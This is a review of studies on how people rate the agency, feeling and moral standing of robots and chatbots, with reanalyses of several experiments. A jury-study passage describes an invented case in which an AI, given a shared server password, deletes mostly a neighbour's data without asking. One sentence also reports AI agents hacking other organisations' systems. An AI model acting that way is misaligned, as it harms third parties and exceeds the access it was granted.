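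The study covered 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including a rock, a river, an ant, a toddler and a corporation. Each participant rated a random 13 of the 26, so roughly 490 people rated each one. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then moved sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). Two questions measured agency by asking to what extent the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and to what extent it can exercise self-control. Two more measured patiency, one about physical or emotional pain and the other about physical or emotional pleasure. Moral agency and moral patiency had two questions each. Unlike respondents in the 2007 survey, these participants could say that an entity feels nothing at all.

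| Average rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 21.85 (Jennie) | 39.42 (Cicero) | 4.01 (rock) | 93.72 |
| Patiency | 4.86 (Roomba) | 16.87 (Jennie) | 3.64 (plate) | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | 23.20 (Roomba) | 54.58 (Tesla car) | 9.33 (plate) | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | 18.41 (Roomba) | 35.92 (Jennie) | 11.74 (rock) | 95.39 |

Jennie is a robot puppy, Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner, and Cicero is a program by Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The Tesla car had the company's "Full Self-Driving" software.

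All fourteen AIs scored higher on agency than on patiency, and even the lowest agency score (21.85) was above the highest patiency score (16.87). The gap is between low-to-moderate agency and almost no patiency. No AI reached 40 for agency. The plate's patiency score of 3.64 probably comes from a few careless answers rather than a belief that plates can feel, so a score of about 4 is effectively zero. Roomba scored barely above that, ChatGPT's patiency score did not differ significantly from a rock's, and even Jennie scored far below an ant.

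The corporation fits the phrase "able to act but unable to feel" better than any of the machines. Participants rated it much higher in agency than any AI, and only slightly higher in patiency than Jennie.

Some of the agency results look odd. An ant scored clearly above every AI, while a toddler did not score significantly above Cicero. One of the two agency questions was about self-control, which counts against toddlers, and the ant's description mentioned building nests and defending the colony. The questions also left out memory, knowledge and reasoning, the capacities that people most readily attribute to machines. When Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked about a broader set of thinking abilities, ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence.

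### Agency and patiency from one machine to the next

Participants rated Jennie, a robot puppy, lowest of the AIs for agency and highest for patiency. They had read that Jennie responds to touch and sound with realistic movements, facial expressions and vocalisations, and had seen a picture that looked like a dog. Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Replika, a companion chatbot whose description mentioned "emotional support and empathic interactions", had the next highest ratings for patiency. Cicero and AlphaZero (which plays chess and Go better than any person) were rated highest for agency but well below Jennie for patiency.

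Autonomy had a similar one-sided association. Participants gave AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out by itself, slightly more agency than ChatGPT, but there was no significant difference in patiency. This suggests that people who learn that a system works by itself may credit it with somewhat more ability to act but no more ability to feel. The comparison has become more relevant as AI companies have moved from chatbots that answer questions towards agents that do whole jobs.

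These comparisons don't show what causes the differences in ratings. Jennie differs from Cicero in its body, purpose and cuteness, and these features were not randomly assigned. The descriptions also contained some of the answers, as Kismet's did in 2007. Telling people that Cicero can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies" comes close to telling them that it makes plans.

### Higher scores for moral agency

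To measure moral agency, participants rated how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome. The Tesla scored 54.58, which was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's score but far below a corporation's. Sophia, Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa had the next highest scores, above every animal except the chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat.

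People rated Cicero highest for agency but much lower than the Tesla for moral agency, perhaps because a car can kill someone, whereas Cicero can only betray players in a board game. The first question may also measure something other than moral agency. Someone could give a high answer because they think it would be terrible for a car to run a person over, without thinking that the car would have done wrong.

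Moral patiency ratings were lower, with all the AIs scoring below the ant but most scoring above the three inanimate objects. Perceived agency and perceived feeling each helped predict both moral ratings.

Rating a machine on a slider has no consequences, so it is useful to see how people divide the blame for a particular harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans on Prolific to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to speed up his website. To free space, the AI deletes all ordering and delivery data more than a week old without asking, and most of it belongs to the neighbour. The jurors divided the fault between the neighbour, the restaurant owner, the AI company and the AI itself.

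In 37% of answers on this case, jurors assigned the AI at least some of the fault. That fell to about 10% in a case about a diet plan, where the AI's advice had not caused the injury. Across all four cases, 36% of jurors blamed the AI at least once. Jurors also rated the AI systems they use in their own lives, and those who saw more agency in these systems assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the cases (a correlation of 0.12). The data are also compatible with no relationship. Legal fault is narrower than moral responsibility, and jurors may have cared more about what the AI did in each case than about what such systems can do in general.

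### Earlier devices, and ChatGPT before and after

More than one study has found low ratings. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* summarises an earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues, who asked people to rate eight real devices alongside living things such as bacteria and chimpanzees. The devices were Alexa, Siri, Roomba, Sophia, the humanoid robot Atlas, a video-calling robot called Beam, a rolling ball called Sphero and a digital companion called Maslo. None was a large language model, which suggests the ratings were made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

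People rated all eight devices as having more agency than a human fetus but less than a frog, and less patiency than the fetus. Roomba scored lowest for patiency and Beam for agency, which makes sense because a person drives Beam by remote control. The humanoids, Sophia and Atlas, had the highest scores. *Mind the robot!*, which is probably an account of the same research, covered 24 characters, including well-known fictional robots. Robots scored far below humans on both dimensions but varied considerably among themselves, and the ratings depended on the rater's age.

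In a later study, Jacobs and colleagues asked people to rate ChatGPT, showed them three short prompts with its answers, and asked again. People rated it higher on agency than on patiency, and both ratings went up after they saw the answers. Fluent answers are clearly evidence of thinking but less obviously evidence of feeling, so patiency ratings may have risen because seeing more intelligence in ChatGPT made people more willing to believe that it feels. But the answers could also have raised each rating separately, for example by sounding friendly as well as clever, so the result does not establish that a change in one rating caused a change in the other.

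### Is any current AI sentient?

Another way to measure patiency is to ask people directly whether any existing AI can feel. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider moral concern, does this in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, which used new, nationally representative samples of US adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The surveys define "sentient" as able to have positive and negative experiences, which is close to patiency. The table gives the results for three of the five years. The 2021 and 2026 figures come from the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

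| Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | Think some current AI is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| November to December 2021 | 1,232 | 18% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,099 | 17% |
| November 2026 | 1,344 | 17% |

In late 2024, 45% of respondents said that no sentient AI exists and 38% said they did not know. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports that in a 2023 AIMS survey, 20% thought that at least some existing AIs were sentient, but only 10% thought that ChatGPT was.

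Papers on language models cite a much larger figure. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that people who used it more often attributed more. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 67% of 300 US residents, which appears to be the same result.

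The word "some" probably explains much of the gap between the 67% of people who see some consciousness in ChatGPT and the 10% who think it is sentient. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes Colombatto and Fleming's result as a majority attributing "some possibility" of consciousness to language models. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious would count towards that majority, but would sensibly answer "no" or "not sure" if asked whether it is sentient. "Consciousness" is also a vaguer word than "pain". In the 2007 survey it was almost as closely related to agency as to patiency, so some people may take it to mean being awake, aware or intelligent.

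The newest ratings of chatbots fit the lower figure. In a November 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues asked their 199 jurors the same four questions about agency and patiency as the 26-entity study, but about AI systems the jurors use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On a scale from 0 to 100, 66% chose 0 for both pain and pleasure. The jurors had already spent most of an hour on cases about AI and the law, in which they learned that an AI is not a legal person. This may have made them less inclined to credit it with feelings.

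Their agency ratings were less consistent than their patiency ratings. The two patiency questions had a reliability of 0.92, but the questions about planning and self-control had a reliability of only 0.60, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. People who thought their chatbot could plan often did not think it could control itself. This is further evidence that people don't treat agency as a single ability when they judge machines.

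Survey results also depend on who takes part. In late 2024 the AIMS team gave the same survey to its usual national sample and to 1,510 people on Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 11% of the Prolific group thought sentient AI exists, compared with 17% of the national sample, and 64% ruled it out, compared with 45%. The Prolific group also rated AI minds about 5 points lower out of 100. Both the 26-entity study and the jury study used Prolific, so they may somewhat understate how much mind the general public sees in AI. Even with 5 points added, every AI would still be rated far below an ant in patiency.

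### Have ratings risen as AI has improved?

AI improved greatly between the first AIMS survey and the latest. In 2021 most Americans had never talked to a capable chatbot. By 2026 Nguyen and colleagues cited agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked into other organisations' computer systems. If people judged minds by ability, agency ratings should have risen, and so should patiency ratings if people also took ability as a sign of feeling.

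The AIMS surveys offer the best evidence because they repeat the same questions. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how far current robots and AIs can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings. The first two ratings roughly measure agency and the last two patiency. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report that all four ratings rose between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. By November 2026, according to the Sentience Institute, the ratings for emotions and feelings had fallen back to their 2021 levels. The share who think some current AI is sentient hardly changed, going from 18% to 17%. Allowing for sampling error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two.

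Perceived patiency rose a little and then fell, while AI became steadily more capable. Perceived agency rose at first, but it is not clear whether the rise continued, because the 2026 announcement does not report how the ratings for thinking and rationality changed. Ratings of AI's ability to reason have probably not fallen below their 2021 level, but people may have become more demanding about what counts as reasoning.

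Comparisons between different studies cannot fill this gap. In a 2007 survey, people rated Kismet, a robot that could babble and pull faces, above a chimpanzee for agency. ChatGPT can write a working program, but people rated it below an ant in a study published in 2025. Machines had not become less capable, but the two studies measured agency differently. The earlier survey asked people to compare characters in pairs on seven agency capacities, while the later study used sliders and only two capacities. Chen and colleagues' ratings of language models from November 2024 and August 2025 are closer together in time, but their averages cover different sets of capacities.

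The same question can mean different things in different years. People asked about "robots and AIs" may have thought of film robots in 2021 and of a customer service chatbot in 2026. In 2023, people rated language models lower than AI in general. If more people now picture a language model when they answer the general question, the average rating could fall even if nobody has changed their mind about any particular system.

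The same problem may explain why the AIMS ratings are so high. The average across all four capacities was about 46 out of 100 in the national sample in late 2024. Even if thinking and rationality had averaged 70, emotions and feelings would have averaged about 21, which is higher than Jennie or any other real system scored in the 26-entity study. People seem to give higher ratings to AI in general than to a named product shown in a photograph.

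The trend also casts doubt on the idea that using chatbots makes people see feelings in them, which is a natural reading of Colombatto and Fleming's finding about frequent users. If it did, the enormous growth in use since 2023 should have raised the ratings, unless something else was lowering them. Perhaps people who already suspect that a chatbot has feelings enjoy talking to it more, and so use it more. Or perhaps use does raise the ratings, but growing hostility to AI has outweighed that effect. The Sentience Institute found that by 2026 Americans had become much more worried about AI and felt less socially connected to it. People who resent a technology may be less willing to say that it has feelings, whatever they have seen it do.

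### Do people mean these ratings literally?

People can give the hospital robot the same slider rating, such as 40 out of 100 for making plans, for different reasons. Some may believe that it really has plans, though simpler ones than a person's. Others may believe that nothing mental is going on, but that "planning" is a fair word for how its software calculates routes. Some may be playing along, like a child who says that a toy dog is hungry. Others may have no opinion and so choose a number near the middle. Still others may treat the robot as a planner because this helps them predict that it will avoid a busy ward, without wondering whether it really plans.

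Dennett used the chess computer as an example of a machine that people treat as having wants because doing so is convenient. On this view, a player can predict its moves equally well whether or not they think it really wants anything. People often conclude that someone can attribute a mental state to a machine without believing the state is real.

Whether someone can attribute a plan to a robot without believing that it has one depends on what "attribute" means. If it means believing, then a chess player who only talks as if the machine had goals has not attributed any goals to it. A rating would then be only fallible evidence that the person had made an attribution. Researchers would need further questions to find out whether the person was expressing a belief, pretending or using a convenient shorthand, and studies of mind perception rarely include them.

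Part of the measured gap between agency and patiency could come from the wording of the questions, because people use some words more loosely than others. People say that a satnav plans a route or that a thermostat controls the temperature without committing themselves to a view about its mind, but there is no comparable everyday sense in which a satnav is in pain. They might therefore give a robot 40 for planning and 0 for pain while believing that it has no mind at all. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the ratings vary in sensible ways from one machine to another, but the studies don't show how much of it wording explains.

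Low patiency ratings are easier to take at face value. Two thirds of the jurors set both pain and pleasure to 0, which leaves little room for a non-literal interpretation. The AIMS question about sentience is also fairly literal, because it gives a definition, asks whether such a thing exists and lets people say they are not sure.

Even so, people may hesitate to admit to an unpopular belief. In the 2026 AIMS survey, almost 70% agreed that most people who are important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings (Gault, 2026, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*). Someone who half suspects that a chatbot can suffer, but expects friends to find this ridiculous, might well answer "no". The survey's anonymity should reduce this pressure but may not remove it.

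Indirect tests, such as the Sally-Anne test, avoid some of this pressure. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who expects Sally to look in the basket is predicting her behaviour from her false belief. Researchers can put a robot in Sally's place. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites evidence that people's answers to tests like this one often differ from what they say when asked directly whether a robot has a mind. For feelings, however, the indirect and direct measures agreed. People may therefore use a robot's "beliefs" to predict where it will go, but still say in a survey that it has none.

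## Does saying a machine can feel make it seem more capable?

The best-known evidence that saying a machine can feel makes it seem more capable comes from an experiment in which people bargained with a virtual robot. Those who had read that the robot could feel rated it higher on both agency and patiency. Reading that it could reason also raised its agency ratings but had no clear effect on patiency. The experiment is therefore known for showing that perceived feeling affects perceived agency but not the reverse.

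It first appeared in *What's on Your Virtual Mind?* (2019), a conference paper by Minha Lee, Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and two colleagues. *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges* (2021), by Lee, Lucas and Gratch, reported a negotiation study with 226 people and a study of two simpler bargaining games with 202. The two papers almost certainly use the same negotiation data, because Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Interactional Morality* (2021), lists both as part of the thesis and describes only one negotiation study, also with 226 people. The two papers therefore provide one test of the cross-effects in a negotiation, and the games study provides a second in a different setting.

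### Four robots with the same strategy

Both studies were two-by-two experiments with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about a robot that either could or could not reason, and either could or could not feel. The reasoning robots had "state-of-the-art" artificial intelligence, were capable of sophisticated logical thinking, and could work out how their actions and emotional expressions would affect other people's emotions. The others had "simple" artificial intelligence and could do neither. The feeling robots felt emotions and reacted to the emotions other people expressed, while the unfeeling ones did not.

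In the negotiation study, a shortened description stayed on the screen beside a picture of the robot, and the robot talked in a matching style.

| Robot | From the shortened description | Some of its lines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reasons nor feels | "does not have a complex disposition to think, feel, and reflect" | "Affirmative." "Does not compute." |
| Feels only | "a complex disposition to feel, but cannot think or reflect" | "Yay! I'm happy." |
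| Reasons only | "a complex disposition to think and reflect, but cannot feel" | "This is the most logical offer." "You seem to be upset." |
| Reasons and feels | "a complex disposition to think, feel, and reflect" | "I feel so good about negotiating with you!" |

Participants could send the robot emojis and ready-made messages. If a participant sent a sad emoji, the robot that could only reason kept a neutral face and said the participant seemed upset. The robot that could neither reason nor feel answered every emoji with "does not compute". The robots that could feel said how they felt and changed their expressions.

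The participant and the robot had six minutes to divide seven clocks, five crates of records, five paintings and five lamps. Each clock was worth 4 points to either side, and each painting 2. Records were worth 3 points each to the participant and 1 to the robot, while lamps were worth 1 to the participant and 3 to the robot, so both sides could gain by swapping records for lamps. Every robot opened with the same greedy offer of 40 points for itself and 16 for the participant, with one of each item left undecided. All four robots then followed the same strategy, adjusting their offers if the participant revealed preferences and rejecting unfair deals. Differences in how people rated the robots therefore can't come from one robot having a better strategy than another.

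In the games study, people read the descriptions but did not talk to the robot. They divided 20 lottery tickets between themselves and the robot, first in a dictator game, where it had to accept whatever they gave it, and then in an ultimatum game, where it could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many tickets people would give up, but they also asked how much moral concern the robot deserved.

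After the bargaining, participants in both studies rated the robot from 1 to 7 on seven agency capacities and ten patiency capacities, adapted from the 2007 survey.

### Which descriptions changed which ratings

Each cell of this table shows the average for the two robots without the ability, then the average for the two with it, then partial eta squared in brackets.

| Study and ability | Perceived agency | Perceived patiency |
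|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, reasoning | 2.89 to 4.01 (.14) | No averages given; p = .11 (.01) |
| Negotiation, feeling | 2.77 to 4.14 (.19) | 1.88 to 3.44 (.24) |
| Games, reasoning | 2.88 to 4.09 (.12) | 2.47 to 3.03 (.03) |
| Games, feeling | 3.03 to 3.94 (.07) | 2.15 to 3.35 (.12) |

All the effects were statistically significant except that of reasoning on patiency in the negotiation. Both cross-effects were significant in the games study, so "but not the reverse" is true only of the negotiation. Lee and colleagues don't claim a one-way effect in the 2021 article either. In reviewing earlier work, they write that assumptions about agency can drive perceptions of patiency "and vice versa".

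The studies were not designed to test the cross-effects. The ratings were manipulation checks, which show whether participants took in what they read. A description of reasoning should raise agency ratings and a description of feeling should raise patiency ratings, and both did. Each description also affected the other rating. Lee and colleagues treated this as unsurprising, citing the correlation of 0.90 between agency and patiency that researchers often attribute to the 2007 survey. They did not predict which cross-effect would be larger or test the difference.

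Describing a robot as able to feel and describing it as able to reason seem to have had roughly similar effects on agency ratings, which is surprising because only the second description was about thinking. In the negotiation study, the feeling description raised agency ratings by 1.37 points and the reasoning description raised them by 1.12. That gap of 0.25 is well within what chance could produce with this many people, so it doesn't show that feeling makes a robot seem more capable than reasoning does. In the games study the order was reversed, with increases of 0.91 for feeling and 1.21 for reasoning.

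The article contains some misprints, such as negative averages for the number of times people sent certain messages. The figures for the ratings look sound because they agree with each other. In the negotiation study, for example, partial eta squared should equal F / (F + 222), where F is the test statistic for an effect and 222 is the number of participants minus the number of groups. For the effect of feeling on agency, F was 53.42, which gives the reported value of 0.19.

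### An estimate for each robot

Lee and colleagues give averages for pairs of robots, such as the two that could feel, but not for each of the four. The individual averages can be reconstructed because neither study found a significant interaction, so the effects of the two descriptions roughly add up.

In the negotiation study, the average agency rating was about 3.45. Being able to feel raised a robot's rating about 0.69 points above this average, and being unable to feel lowered it by the same amount. For reasoning, the difference was 0.56 points each way. The robot that could reason but not feel should therefore have scored about 3.45 + 0.56 − 0.69, or 3.3. The one that could feel but not reason should have scored about 3.45 − 0.56 + 0.69, or 3.6. The table shows the same calculation for all four robots. For patiency in the negotiation study, it treats the effect of reasoning as zero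 because that effect was unreliable.

| Robot (reconstructed averages) | Agency, negotiation | Patiency, negotiation | Agency, games | Patiency, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reasons nor feels | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Feels only | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Reasons only | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Reasons and feels | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

These averages are reconstructions, not published results. The interactions were small, so the true averages are probably within about 0.15 points of them.

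The robot that could only reason fits the phrase "able to act but unable to feel", and people rated it higher for agency than for patiency, by about 1.4 points in the negotiation and 1.2 in the games. But its agency scores were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, even though participants had read that it was a sophisticated thinker. Only the robot that could also feel scored above the midpoint for agency.

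When a robot was described as able to feel but unable to think, participants in both studies still rated its agency slightly higher than its patiency. They also thought it about as capable as the robot that could only reason. The two robots' ratings differed by around 0.3 points in each study, but in opposite directions, and the differences could easily be due to chance. If this holds for other machines, a hospital robot that can feel fear but can't plan a route might seem about as capable as one that can plan routes but feels nothing.

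### Are the two cross-effects really different?

A p-value of .11 means that chance could fairly easily have produced an effect of the size observed, not that reasoning had no effect on patiency. Two effects also don't necessarily differ because one is significant and the other is not, since their p-values may fall just on either side of the threshold. To show that the effect is stronger in one direction, researchers have to compare the two cross-effects directly.

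The published figures allow an approximate comparison. In a design like this, F is a difference divided by its standard error, then squared. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance between samples. In the negotiation study, feeling raised patiency by 1.56 points, with an F of 71.24, so the standard error was 1.56 / √71.24, or about 0.185. The effect of reasoning on patiency had an F of 2.57. If its standard error was about the same, the effect was √2.57 × 0.185, or roughly 0.3 points.

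F does not indicate the direction of an effect, but describing the robot as able to reason presumably raised patiency, as it did in the games study. If so, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. It includes both zero and 0.56, the effect in the games study, so the two studies do not contradict each other. An average of their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, is about 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.7. Together, the studies suggest that describing a robot as able to reason makes people see it as slightly more able to feel.

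By the same kind of average, the effect of feeling on agency was about 1.2 points, three times the effect of reasoning on patiency. In the negotiation study, the gap between these two cross-effects was about 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the games study, the gap was 0.35, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.0, which includes zero. The negotiation data therefore support an asymmetry, based on the direct comparison of the two effects rather than on one result being significant and the other not.

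The feeling manipulation was stronger than the reasoning manipulation, but the difference is too small to explain the asymmetry. In the negotiation, the feeling manipulation raised patiency by 1.56 points, while the reasoning manipulation raised agency by 1.12. This makes sense, because the feeling robots could show emotion for six minutes and did nothing that contradicted their description, whereas the robots that supposedly could not reason bargained as well as the others. If the reasoning manipulation had been as strong as the feeling one, and its effect on patiency had grown in proportion, that effect would have been about 0.4 points instead of 0.3, still far below the 1.37 points by which the feeling manipulation raised agency.

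The games study is fairer in this respect, because each manipulation raised the rating it targeted by about 1.2 points. The cross-effects in that study were closer together, at 0.91 and 0.56. The dialogue and facial expressions in the negotiation study may therefore have caused part of the asymmetry. However, the two studies also differed in task and participants, and the difference between their results could be due to chance.

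The patiency scale may also have been less sensitive than the agency scale. In the negotiation, unfeeling robots' patiency ratings averaged 1.88, close to the lowest possible score of 1. Someone who is certain that a machine can't feel hunger or pain will choose 1. Reading that the machine reasons might make them slightly less certain, but they would probably still choose 1. Agency ratings were nearer the middle of the scale, where small changes of mind are more likely to change the answer.

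Another difficulty is that 78 participants in the negotiation study never engaged with the negotiation screen and ran out of time. Lee and colleagues excluded them from the bargaining results, but the study's famous result comes from the mind ratings, which include all 226 participants. About a third of the raters had therefore read the robot's description but seen little or nothing of how it responded to a person. If the dialogue mattered, its effect on those who did negotiate was probably larger than the published averages suggest. Some of the 78 may also have answered the rating questions carelessly, which would tend to weaken every effect.

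### Agency questions that mention feelings

To conclude that perceived patiency raises perceived agency, we have to assume that the emotional descriptions and dialogue made the robot seem able to feel, and that this made it seem more capable. But the descriptions and dialogue could also have raised the agency ratings directly, because some of the agency questions were about emotions.

Three of the seven agency questions asked whether the robot seemed able to understand other people's feelings, hold back its own desires and emotions, and communicate what it thinks or feels. The other four were about planning, morality, memory and thought.

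A robot that says "Yay! I'm happy" is conveying a feeling. One that responds to a sad emoji by saying that the other person's sadness makes it sad also seems to understand how that person feels. A participant could agree more strongly that the robot conveys feelings and understands other people's without thinking that it remembers or plans better. The question about self-restraint may have worked similarly, since a robot without desires or emotions has none to restrain.

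The ratings for understanding feelings, conveying feelings and self-restraint could account for most of the 1.37-point rise in the average of the seven ratings. That rise equals 9.6 points in total. If these three ratings each rose by 2.5 points, they would contribute 7.5 of the 9.6, and the other four would have risen by only about half a point each. The three could explain the whole effect if each rose by about 3.2 points. Understanding and conveying feelings probably couldn't explain it by themselves, because each would have had to rise by 4.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Lee and colleagues report only the average of all seven ratings, so the actual figures may be quite different.

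The games study had no dialogue, but it did not avoid the problem completely. Its feeling robots "reacted" to other people's emotions, which suggests that the robots noticed those emotions. Agency ratings rose by 6.4 points in total, and a rise of 3.2 points on each of the two questions about understanding and conveying feelings could explain all of it.

There is much less overlap in the other direction. Good reasoning might directly suggest only one of the qualities in the patiency questions, having experiences and being aware of things. The other questions covered longing, embarrassment, fear, hunger, joy, pain, pleasure, pride and anger. Even if people connected thinking and feeling equally strongly in both directions, the questionnaire could still show a larger effect of feeling on agency, because evidence of feeling counted towards several agency questions, while evidence of reasoning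 counted towards at most one patiency question. This is the most serious objection to the claim that perceived feeling affects perceived agency but not the reverse.

Lee and colleagues made these choices partly because the 2007 survey classed understanding feelings and communication as agency, so by that definition a robot that does them better has more agency. They also wanted to separate recognising an emotion from having one, and they criticised earlier research for treating the expression of an emotion as the emotion itself. The robot that calmly says "You seem to be upset" is a clever way to show recognition without feeling. But there was no robot that felt emotions without expressing them. In the negotiation study, the robot that felt emotions also expressed them, so the ratings can't show whether the feeling or the expression made it seem more capable.

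People also don't treat the seven capacities as a single ability. Weisman and colleagues found that memory and understanding feelings belong to separate groups. A higher agency score could therefore mean people thought the robot was more socially aware, without thinking it was better at remembering or planning.

The emotional robots may also have seemed cleverer because they talked more like people. Lee suggests that participants might have wondered why a robot that supposedly couldn't reason "talks like an ATM or a child" while playing a sophisticated game. "Does not compute" sounds like an ATM, while "Yay! I'm happy" sounds like a child, who is much more capable. If this were the whole explanation, feeling should have made a bigger difference for the robots that couldn't reason, because the unfeeling robot that could reason already spoke in full sentences. The study found no such interaction,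 although with fewer than 60 people per robot it could have missed a moderate one.

### Did people bargain as if the feeling robots were more capable?

The bargaining results are another check, because they don't depend on how the agency questions were worded. If feeling made a robot seem more capable in the same way that reasoning did, we might expect the two descriptions to affect bargaining similarly.

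Only reasoning had a significant effect on either side's points. Participants averaged 28.8 points against the robots that could reason and 26.7 against those that could not. The robots averaged 34.1 points if they could reason and 37.1 if they could not. Feeling did change how people communicated. They sent more happy and surprised emojis to the robots that could feel, and more often told those robots that it was important for both sides to be happy with the agreement.

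This fits the idea that emotional dialogue made the robots seem more sociable without making them seem better at thinking, but the evidence is weak. The effects of reasoning were small, and the data don't firmly rule out similar-sized effects of feeling. The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of how capable people thought the robots were, since participants did worse against the ones that supposedly could not reason. Lee and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that a supposedly simple robot that bargained well made people question their beliefs about it, which may have distracted them from the game. Participants rated the robots' minds only once, after the negotiation, so the ratings can't show whether anyone's view of the robot changed during bargaining.

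The existing data should allow a more direct check. Lee and colleagues collected a separate rating for each of the seven agency capacities, so researchers could compare memory, planning and thought with the capacities that involve emotions. If the feeling robots also scored higher for memory and planning, the overlap in the questions could not be the whole explanation.

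## Is the effect really one-way?

Lee and colleagues found a one-way pattern only in their negotiation study. A later and much larger set of experiments found effects in both directions. Describing a machine as able to feel made it seem more able to act, and describing it as able to act made it seem more able to feel. The first effect was stronger, but less than twice as strong.

These experiments come from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank and two colleagues presented at a conference in April 2026. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments (they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand), in which they told 2,702 American adults on Prolific about an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. They varied whether Corion had autonomy (the capacity to govern itself) and sentience (the capacity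 to sense and feel). Sentience is close to patiency, but autonomy is only one part of agency.

Before writing the descriptions, Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 other people to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. In the first, 124 people wrote their own definitions. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. The main capacities for autonomy included free will, self-control and changing one's goals. For sentience, people emphasised pain, pleasure and moods, but also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions.

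The pilots show that many people would take "sentient" to mean that a machine can think and choose as well as feel, so using the word in an experiment could by itself raise agency ratings. The descriptions of Corion therefore listed specific capacities, although the first three experiments also used "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels.

### Describing one capacity at a time

Everyone read that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first experiment, 254 people also read seven statements about its autonomy. One version of Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts completely independently, while the other can do neither. In a short story illustrating the difference, the autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The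 other Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

All participants then read about a workday when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterward, they rated Corion from 0 to 100 on six questions about autonomy, such as whether it can decide its own goals, and six about sentience, such as whether it can feel pain or perceive with its senses.

The autonomous Corion averaged 75 for autonomy, and the other averaged 12. The autonomous one also scored about 30 points higher for sentience (d = 1.30), although participants had read nothing about its feelings.

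The second experiment, with 256 new people, varied sentience and left autonomy out. The sentient Corion had a wide range of moods and felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze, while the other felt nothing. On average, participants rated the sentient Corion 69 for sentience and the other 6. They also rated the sentient one about 37 points higher for autonomy (d = 1.64).

When people learned about only one capacity, sentience or autonomy, that information had a very large effect on how they judged the other. The effect of sentience on autonomy was about 7 points larger than the reverse, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 15, and the two groups of participants came from separate experiments. These results alone are weak evidence that one direction is stronger.

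The 30-point effect also means that the autonomous Corion averaged at least 30 for sentience, since the other Corion could not score below 0. The highest patiency score of any AI in the 26-entity study was 17. Some of the difference probably comes from the question about the senses, because people are more willing to believe that a machine can see than that it can suffer.

### Describing both capacities

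In the third experiment, which had the full two-by-two design, Pauketat and colleagues randomly assigned 741 people to read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither, with the two sets of statements side by side. The fourth repeated this with 1,451 people but removed the labels "sentience" and "autonomy", in case treating the two as separate had clashed with what people thought the words meant.

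Both cross-effects were still statistically significant, but they were much smaller. In the third experiment, partial eta squared was .02 for the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience and .05 for the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy. In the fourth, they were .02 and .04. Converted to Cohen's d, the first effect fell from 1.30 to about 0.25, and the second from 1.64 to about 0.44. If the ratings were about as spread out as in the first two experiments, the first effect was roughly 5 points instead of 30, and the second roughly 9 instead of 37.

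The most likely explanation is that people fill in what they are not told. Unless people read that Corion has no moods or emotions, they have to guess whether it feels anything. They may guess that it does, because an assistant that sets its own goals and stops working to read about the wind sounds rather like a person. There is similar evidence from outside AI. In *Reasoning about sentience and animacy*, Weisman, Markman and Dweck gave people single facts about things they could not see. According to Pauketat and colleagues, people who heard that such a thing had emotions or could perceive also tended to think it could move by itself.

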